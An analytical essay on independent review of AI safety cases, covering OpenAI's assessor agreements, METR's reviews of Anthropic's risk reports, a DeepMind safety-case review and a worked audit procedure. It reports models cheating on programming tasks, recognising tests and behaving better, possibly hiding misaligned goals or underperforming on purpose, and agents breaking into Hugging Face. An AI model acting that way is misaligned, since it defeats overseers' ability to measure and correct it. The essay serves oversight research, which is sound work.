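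A reviewer seems more likely to find what a developer hasn't pointed to by searching freely within a narrow subject than by reading files the developer chose on a broad one. METR can draw its own random samples from the run, so it doesn't have to trust the developer to select them, but it can't follow a clue that leads outside the run.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as a review.

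Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which is strong evidence that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four agreements covers the main job in Amodei's plan, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Transluce may come closer to doing that job in early 2027, in a planned follow-up of about eight weeks that would include how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

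OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman had already announced something larger than a pilot, so this reply is not the fair account it would be for a pilot alone. In its announcement, OpenAI says the assessments support its commitment to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September. Mowshowitz observes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

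### Employees whom the developer didn't choose

Apollo's agreement makes it difficult to interview staff in confidence. WXPR reports that if an employee outside OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation turns substantive. Apollo can ask for more names to be added to the list, but an engineer who wanted to mention the second run quietly couldn't do so without OpenAI knowing.

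Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". The messages would also help, because people wrote them before they knew a reviewer would come.

Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is reasonable because employees can be wrong, and a rumour in an official report could do unfair damage. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule works well only when the record that would confirm the information falls within the agreed models and periods.

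Shortly before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. thezvi describes OpenAI's stated reason as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and leaves open whether it was justified. All three have said that the new arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that when he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

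People who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral witnesses, but Transluce's description of its own access supports them on this point. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may make remaining staff afraid to speak to reviewers. In the earlier example, a reviewer who interviewed all five engineers had a 67% chance of hearing about the second run. If fear of dismissal cuts each engineer's chance of mentioning it from 20% to 5%, the reviewer's chance falls to 23%. OpenAI could reduce some of that fear by stating in writing what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

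### Who pays, and who else they work for

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems to give reviewers more access than OpenAI's does, but less independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although it says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The two companies also have other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. An Accenture evaluator who found a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that colleagues sell.

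On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's pay does not depend on its findings.

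Accenture seems to fail the second condition. The letter's third condition is weak because a flat fee from the developer satisfies it, and the developer can still punish unfavorable findings by not hiring the evaluator again. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more honestly when a central fund paid them and the factories didn't choose them. An evaluator could meet every condition in the letter without either protection.

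Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that almost any competent evaluator will have a friend or former colleague at a developer. Disclosing such ties helps, but financial independence from the developer seems more important than having no personal ties to it.

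The developer can also influence who conducts the review. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce embeds, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is inevitable when reviewers will see unreleased models, but the same power would let a developer exclude the most stubborn critic among the nominees without anyone outside knowing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to this control over people and terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Reviewers could address much of the objection by publishing how many of their nominees the developer rejected.

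OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before a reviewer publishes them. This was one of seven principles for assessors that it released in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes good sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but less for a gap in a safety argument, which nobody can exploit and which a board may need to know about before it approves the release.

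### When silence should count against the developer

A reviewer who asks for a record and doesn't get it has to decide whether to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the record is unfavourable. In England, a judge may draw an adverse inference when a party doesn't call a witness, but only if there is already some evidence on the point, even if weak, and the party could have called the witness. The judge draws no inference if the party gives a good reason for not calling the witness, and a weaker inference if the reason is only partly convincing.

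These conditions carry over quite well to a safety review. If a cloud provider's records show computing jobs that the safety case doesn't mention, and the developer refuses to hand over the jobs' output or explain the refusal, the reviewer should suspect that the output hurts the developer's claim. A reviewer who has no such evidence, and only feels that a company this large must have run the test suite twice, has no basis for an inference.

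Withholding a record is much weaker evidence that the record is unfavourable once developers have accepted reasons for withholding. Suppose a reviewer might request 100 records, of which 20 are unfavourable, and the developer withholds all 20. If it also withholds 5% of the 80 favourable records because they really are confidential, that adds four, and a withheld record has an 83% chance of being unfavourable. If half of the favourable records are confidential, the developer withholds 40 of them, and the chance falls to 33%.

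Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold material for three reasons: technical infeasibility, security risk and protection of intellectual property. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is worthwhile, but it concerns only motive, and a record can be both unfavourable and commercially valuable. Such records may be common. In the invented developer's second run, the model did better than in the first because it had better tools, and a competitor would want to see the output for the same reason.

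A neutral person could read each withheld record and reject false claims of confidentiality. Suppose half of the 20 unfavourable records are truly confidential and the neutral person catches nine of the ten false claims made for the others. Nine unfavourable records are then released, and 11 remain withheld along with 40 favourable ones. The chance that a withheld record is unfavourable is now 22%, hardly more than for a record picked at random. The checking has done a lot of good, but the reviewer can no longer infer much from the fact that a record is withheld. To learn anything about the remaining 11, the reviewer would need the neutral person to say whether each withheld record is favourable. Under the Transluce agreement, disputes about access can go as far as the Safety and Security Committee, but its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, so an outsider would be more convincing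 as the neutral person.

If a developer withholds the evidence for a claim its safety case needs, the board can treat the claim as unsupported without guessing what the evidence contains. The developer may have an excellent reason for withholding it, in which case the board should think no worse of the developer. But the board still hasn't seen support for the claim, and it can limit the release until somebody it trusts has.

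Adverse inference remains useful where innocent reasons for withholding information are rare, especially when a developer refuses to attest to a simple fact. A statement such as "We ran this suite once" would not reveal training methods or help an attacker. If OpenAI declined to sign such a statement and Apollo reported the refusal, readers could reasonably draw an unfavourable conclusion. The main innocent explanation would be that a cautious lawyer had advised executives not to sign anything during a lawsuit against the company.

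### Access that a developer can't refuse

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to inspect an AI developer. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing these rules. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

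This gives the Commission much of what an investigating reviewer needs, including the power to penalize refusal, which private reviewers lack. But it doesn't create an embedded evaluator. The Commission has to know that something is worth requesting, and its document requests go to the same legal department that assembled the safety case.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, mostly requires reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework, describe how they use outside evaluators, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law gives outside reviewers no right to enter, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This ban arguably covers false attestations to reviewers, which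 would give attestations some of the force they have in a financial audit.

The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Embedded evaluators aren't on that list. The invented developer's engineer would therefore be safer reporting the second run to the state than to the embedded evaluator, whose job is to find it. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would be a small amendment, and would probably be more valuable than giving them another level of access to the model.

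In the week of OpenAI's November announcement, California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Whatever its merits, the suit gives OpenAI an opponent with its own grievance. Before trial, a party to a civil case in California can demand documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath, including people not on a company's approved list. Courts usually protect trade secrets with an order that limits who may read a document. A reason that lets OpenAI withhold a record from Apollo altogether might therefore only keep the public from seeing it in court. Jurors in California may also distrust weak evidence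 from a party that could have produced stronger evidence.

The state also starts with clues. If it can document 80 incidents, it knows which weeks and systems to ask about, as an opponent with correlated information does. Former employees can testify for the state, and a subpoena protects them better than talking privately with an evaluator would.

A lawsuit could make voluntary review harder while it is pending. The state may obtain whatever OpenAI writes for an assessor, so OpenAI's lawyers have a new reason to keep written answers short and to insist that conversations go through them. Litigation is also slow and concerns past conduct. The state may eventually establish what OpenAI knew in July 2026, but a board that has to decide about a model next month will depend on what its reviewers obtained by agreement.

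## What reviews of AI safety cases have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest published series of reviews that a developer has agreed to. METR published five between October 2025 and November 2026. The risk reports are close to safety cases because Anthropic makes claims in them about what its models can and will do, cites evidence, and concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is low. In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case from the outside, and METR's work was the closest precedent they knew of.

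### A wrong answer about training

The first review concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that these models would act on their own in ways that lead to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". They made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that took it more than tens of minutes; it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing such tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

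METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of exchanges. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft and a shared Slack channel for questions. The team also saw a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing staff, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not reached an autonomy threshold.

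Early on, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its conclusions to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. The second matters because developers read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent, and a model penalised for writing such thoughts may learn to leave them out.

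Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem. The problem seems to have returned, because thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists Anthropic exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" among the topics of the August 2026 report.

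Here, the review corrected a factual error with only a follow-up question. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic lied.

METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR planned to interview people who had not seen the company's answers, which is a good design, but it had done only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, though one interview is a very small check on a company of this size.

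METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, depending on how much they threatened the report's conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections. After Anthropic revised its report, the final version of the review had 9 minor and 3 significant objections, some of them new. One of the three significant objections was that a model could learn in training not to mention a misaligned goal, without reasoning about whether to hide it. Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks would not rule this out, because omitting a goal may not be a complex task. METR thought this unlikely for such a limited model, and agreed that the risk was low.

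Anthropic also asked METR to assess the redactions in the public version on four points:

- what kind of material they covered, and how much
- whether the stated reasons for them were good
- whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's
- whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions small and reasonable, but it asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then added a description of what it had shared.

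### Five people who changed their answers

In February 2026, Anthropic shared a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and sent a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version too. METR published both reviews in March and recommends reading the first, because it covers Anthropic's original report.

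It is good practice for reviewers to publish what a developer changed during the review. If they published only their final verdict, readers couldn't tell a developer that submitted a careless safety case and repaired it under questioning from one that got it right the first time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists Anthropic's revisions, which allowed METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones.

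Two major disagreements remained. METR thought Opus 4.6 could recognise many of Anthropic's behavioural tests as artificial, and might behave better for that reason. Those tests had also missed some low-severity misbehaviour. On one set of METR's own long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

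The other disagreement was about the limits of what the model could do. Anthropic's main evidence was a staff survey. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR compared this with the system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes with a model. According to the system card, three of the 16 had first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

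The five participants who gave the unwelcome answer may have misread the question, and asking them again was reasonable. But if a company follows up only with people who gave that answer, it can correct false alarms without finding concerns that the other participants missed. METR also thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five, and said Anthropic's summary somewhat overstated the result. Any careful reader could have noticed the overstatement because the original answers were in a public document.

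METR dropped or downgraded several other objections after Anthropic explained its work privately, and it labelled these objections. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training environments to see whether they rewarded models for seeking power. METR downgraded an objection about this scan from significant to minor after it saw more of the results and learned about further scans and human checks. It also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, although staff had given those a basic check.

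Private answers did not always help Anthropic. The company told METR that its own tests of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions are reasonable, and although readers can't check them, they at least know that METR's view depends on private information.

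Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. However, it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR reworded one minor objection to protect information about training. It also found one of the five redactions in Anthropic's report slightly mislabelled, because the stated reason was public safety but the redaction was partly for the company's own security.

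### A true conclusion that the evidence did not support

METR's May 2026 review covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that models would automate research and development. Anthropic again relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

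METR concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a field. Anthropic proposed changes, and METR's updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support inadequate.

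A board could easily miss the difference between "we agree that the risk is very low" and "the safety case shows that the risk is very low". Only the second statement gives the board a reason to trust the developer's next safety case.

The additional evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already released the model when METR reviewed it. In March, METR had also said that its confidence depended partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident or the discovery of a dramatic new ability. Evidence from public use is better for some risks than others. If a widely used model could automate a field of research, someone would probably publicize it, but sabotage that nobody noticed would go unreported.

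### More access and more redactions

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

METR reviewed that section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight", because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to redact or veto the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises the outcome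 as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

In October 2026, METR reached much the same overall verdict from reading one document as it had in 2025 after ten weeks of questions. People who hear only the verdict would not know how different the two reviews were. Jurkovic and colleagues put the limits of their review at the top, where readers are most likely to see them.

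METR was also working on a much deeper review from mid-August to late October, studying internal data and interviewing employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It believed help from AI was responsible for much of this.

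On 5 November, METR published that assessment together with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed their "early warning threshold". This disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties thresholds for automated research to stronger precautions. It also vindicates METR's complaint in May that Anthropic's argument had neglected acceleration short of full automation.

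METR had far more access this time but could show readers much less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

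Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

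That is a serious argument, since a public explanation of how to speed up AI research could well speed it up elsewhere. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts are most useful when the evidence is this ambiguous. Anthropic could show the same material to a second reviewer under the same confidentiality terms, and both reviewers could write down their conclusions before comparing them.

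### What a team found from the public text

Barrett and colleagues had no confidential material. DeepMind had argued that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a skilled human and basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both abilities, so DeepMind concluded that the model lacked at least one of them.

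The reviewers disputed both steps. They challenged the first by citing the CrowdStrike outage and a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example because Barrett and colleagues set their threshold for severe financial losses at $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that.

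The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not published the "threat modelling and examples" it cited for its claim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked well enough on human employees.

To assess the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model had really done badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. The results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the broad claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The findings on situational awareness were similar.

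Barrett and colleagues avoided giving numbers because they thought these would be too subjective, but an invented example shows how the same result can support one claim much more than another. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident in each claim, and a model for which the claim is true fails the tests 95% of the time. The narrow claim is that the model can't robustly do tasks of this kind. A model that could would fail only 20% of the time, so failure raises confidence in this claim to 83%. The broad claim is that the model doesn't have dangerous stealth in real use. A model that does might still fail the tests 60% of the time, because it has better tools in deployment or fails on purpose, so failure raises confidence in this claim only to 61%.

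The team developed these doubts further in three counter-cases. In the first, it argued that DeepMind's tests could not show that dangerous abilities were absent, because DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model and had tested situational awareness only narrowly.

The second counter-case challenged DeepMind's comparison between supervising an AI system and supervising an employee. AI systems work faster, produce more than people can check, and are more likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. People supervising them may also get tired of alarms or trust the system too much.

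In the third, Barrett and colleagues argued that no set of tests on the model is enough without evidence about the organisation and how it develops and runs the system. Aviation and nuclear power already require this kind of evidence. Their objection is strong if the safety case is used to approve a deployment, but weaker if DeepMind meant it only as research.

The team asked DeepMind about its main claim before starting and let it comment on a draft near the end. The team says that with closer contact, it could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its risks, and only then spent more time on it. That would have been a better use of much of the four person-months. The team spent some of that time reconstructing what DeepMind might have supplied.

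### Writing the assessment instead of marking it

METR has also written its own risk assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run outside the company's control. The report covers 16 February to 16 March.

METR examined what harmful things agents could do (means), why they might try (motive) and whether they would get the chance (opportunity). All four companies let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, according to a collection of METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. METR states that no redacted information was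 important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes.

The main advantage of this approach is that the developer doesn't choose the claims. Asking four companies the same questions also makes omissions easier to notice, because if three of them keep a particular record, the fourth probably could too. But each company still controls access to its own records, and the findings can quickly become outdated. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months after the assessment period ended.

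A reviewer can also get involved earlier, while the developer is still working on its experiments. OpenAI ran experiments to estimate how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 that anyone can download and retrain. METR gave recommendations on these experiments and, in October 2025, published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, according to METR's list of publications.

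Reviewers who advise on method can improve the evidence, whereas those who review a finished safety case can usually only point out that the evidence is weak. If a reviewer had seen the invented developer's test plan, they could have asked for better tools before the first run and would have known how many runs to expect. However, a reviewer who helped design a test is less independent when judging its results, so someone else should probably review the finished case.

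### Which defects the reviews caught

The reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2025 and early 2026 found some of the same kinds of defects as the review of DeepMind's safety case.

| Defect | METR, with confidential access | Barrett and colleagues, with the public text |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear claim | Anthropic did not say how complex a "complex" task was | DeepMind did not define "severe harm" |
| Weak inference | Anthropic treated the model's vulnerability to manipulated prompts as a sign that it was bad at complex tasks | DeepMind inferred from test failures that the model lacked abilities that matter in real use |
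| Missing evidence | Anthropic lacked strong tests of how well the model could reason without revealing it | DeepMind published no threat modelling for a key claim |
| False or misleading statement | Anthropic underestimated the training pressure on the chain of thought, counted a blank survey answer as a "no", and overstated another survey's result | None reported |

Confidential access seems to have made little difference to finding unclear claims and weak inferences, but it mattered more for finding false statements. Barrett and colleagues could hardly have found out how DeepMind trained its model, while METR could question Anthropic repeatedly. Even so, METR caught the overstated survey result by reading a public document.

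"Missing evidence" in the table means evidence that the developer should have produced. Neither METR's 2025 review nor its review of the revised Opus 4.6 report describes finding an unfavourable test run that Anthropic had withheld, like the invented developer's second run. The reviews don't show whether Anthropic had no such run or METR's questions failed to reveal it. METR did learn about the failed scans and the flawed side-task tests, but from Anthropic's own answers.

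These reviews were few and voluntary, with no control group. METR did most of them, mostly of one company, and developers that invite reviewers may be more careful or more open than those that don't. Nobody gave the same safety case to two teams with different access, so differences in the results could be due to the safety cases rather than the access. The long list of gaps in DeepMind's case may also reflect the reviewers' background in system safety and their decision to try to show that the system was unsafe. Nobody can calculate how good any of these methods is without knowing how many defects all the reviewers missed.

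### Eleven months without a filter

At least one serious problem fell outside all of METR's reviews. Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on the company's contractor chats, which numbered about 133 million. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 report. The Next Web considered it more serious than the higher estimate of misalignment risk, which received most of the news coverage.

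METR published three reviews of Anthropic's reports between May 2025 and early May 2026, but none covered chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 and March 2026 reviews were about sabotage by the model, and the May 2026 review covered only automated research. According to the 2025 review, Anthropic's report did not aim to cover risks such as helping novices produce biological weapons. METR's list of publications, which runs to November 2026, includes no review of the section on chemical and biological weapons. Someone who heard that "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report" might reasonably have assumed that the review covered that section. METR's reviews give no assurance about it, though other outsiders may have examined it.

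Dario Amodei later described Anthropic's biological safeguards as "very strong", in a reply that thezvi reproduces. The filters may be that strong when they run, but the gap was in their coverage. A reviewer could not have found it by sending dangerous requests to the filters.

A reviewer would have had to sample conversations from the servers' own records and check whether each had gone through a filter. The filters' log would not have revealed unfiltered conversations, because it would contain only those the filters had checked.

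## One safety case tested step by step

A reviewer who starts from the right records can also find what is missing from the hypothetical developer's safety case. The developer claims that its new model cannot do multi-day research without human help, but the safety case omits the second run of the developer's task suite.

Six people could test this case. Three investigators collect the evidence, then two opponents who took no part in the investigation attack the safety case. A decider whom the developer didn't choose hears both sides. None of the six owns shares in the developer, a condition that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets. The results for this developer are invented, but many of the same problems have come up in real reviews.

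### Fixing the claim and the decision

The claim that the model "cannot carry out multi-day research without human help" is too vague to test. The investigators get the developer to agree to a version with numbers: with the best tools that staff now use, and with nobody correcting it or giving it information after the start, the model completes fewer than one in 20 research projects that would take a skilled person three days. Clicking "approve" doesn't count as help under this wording.

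They also record that the board will use the claim to decide whether it can release the model without the stronger precautions it reserves for automated research. The claim may not be enough to justify that, because AI could speed up research a great deal without automating all of it, as METR objected to Anthropic's similar argument. The investigators therefore tell the board at the start that it needs a separate argument about acceleration.

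The claim also needs an expiry condition. Barrett and colleagues point out that when a safety case relies on a model lacking certain abilities, the developer is usually working to add some of them. Here, the claim lapses if the developer trains the model further or gives it substantially better tools.

This step comes from auditing, where the criteria are in place before anyone looks at the evidence. It catches vague claims and claims that don't fit the decision.

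### A list made before reading the case

Each investigator next spends two days alone with a plain description of the model, listing ways the claim could be false. Their combined list includes these:

- The tools or the time limit held the model back.
- The developer tested an earlier version than the one it plans to release.
- Several copies of the model working together can finish what one copy can't.
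- The model recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose.
- Staff rarely give the model a multi-day project, so the logs contain few chances for it to succeed.

The auditors write, beside each item, the test or record that would settle it. This is the investigating judge's part of the procedure, and it can reveal a possibility the developer never considered.

Barrett and colleagues found that many of the problems they spent six weeks analysing were already in the notes each had made alone at the start. When they reread those notes at the end, they found a few significant points that nobody had developed, such as the assumption that a model either can scheme or can't, with nothing in between. The investigators should also reread their list before they finish.

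### From summaries to raw records

The investigators now open the safety case and trace each piece of evidence to its source, as a financial auditor traces a ledger entry to a contract. For the suite, they read the transcripts of all 12 long tasks and check the scores, the time limit and the model version. For the survey, they ask for the questionnaire and the original answers.

In Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest probability staff could choose for the key question was "<50% chance", so a respondent who thought the danger was 40% likely would have given the same answer as one who thought it impossible. METR also found that the survey's title and wording might have nudged staff towards low answers. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" and recording how long each person had used the model.

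Even a well-designed survey can't replace a measurement. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Staff productivity and the pace of model improvement are different quantities, so the staff may have been right about their own work, but an estimate of the company's overall progress based on their answers could have been far off.

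Tracing also catches summaries that are more confident than the documents behind them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

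The invented developer's log review is too big to repeat in full. The developer supplies logs of 9,600 projects, and the investigators read 300 of them, chosen at random. If the model had finished 0.5% of the projects alone, the sample would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰) of including at least one of these. To raise the chance to 95%, the investigators would have to read 598 logs. Both figures are correct only if the investigators recognise every such project in the sample. If they recognise only 70% of them, the chance with 300 logs falls to 65%.

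Suppose the auditors check a random sample of 300 supplied projects and find none that the model finished alone. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate at which it does so. If the model had finished more than 1% of the supplied projects alone, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding none in the sample.

The investigators find that only 11 of the 300 logs cover multi-day projects that someone had handed to the model, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. The other 289 logs provide almost no evidence about the claim, and the upper bound from 11 projects is 24%.

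### What the developer never supplied

Those calculations apply only to the logs in the folder. Suppose the company actually ran 10,000 projects and left out the logs of 400 from one team, including all 50 that the model had finished alone. The investigators could read all 9,600 supplied logs and find none of those 50, so their detection risk, in the audit risk model's terms, would be 100%.

Test results have the same weakness. Suppose a test favours the claim 95% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. A reader who was 50% confident in the claim should be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%, confident after one favourable result.

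Now suppose the developer ran five independent versions of the test and, if any gave a favourable result, would show one such result without mentioning the other runs. The developer will almost certainly have a favourable result to show if the claim is true, but it will also have one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if the claim is false, so the reader's confidence should rise only to about 55%.

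A reader who saw all five results would have 99.7% confidence if all five were favourable, but less than 0.01% if one was favourable and four were unfavourable. The developer could show the same single result in both situations. The calculation also assumes that the five versions are independent. If they share the same weak tools, they largely repeat each other, and confidence after one favourable result should be between 55% and 76%.

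To find missing logs, the investigators need an index that wasn't compiled by the team that wrote the safety case. The best candidate is a list of computing jobs, either from the cloud provider or from the software that schedules jobs on the company's own machines. Each entry needs only a date, an account name, the model and the files that the job opened. The investigators pick entries at random and ask for the matching logs. If 4% of the logs are missing, as in the example, a sample of 100 entries has a 98% chance of including at least one without a log. This is far less work than reading all 9,600 logs, and it can reveal that others are missing, which reading them can't.

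Random sampling would probably miss a single hidden test run, so the investigators check every job that opened the task suite's files. They find two runs, although the safety case reports one.

Before comparing anything, the auditors ask an executive to sign a statement that the developer's register of runs is complete. This combines the auditor's test for completeness with the duty of disclosure that English courts impose on a party who appears without the opposing party. It can catch both the missing run and a false statement about it. But the index won't include runs on an employee's own computer or a contractor's machines, and someone with enough access could edit it.

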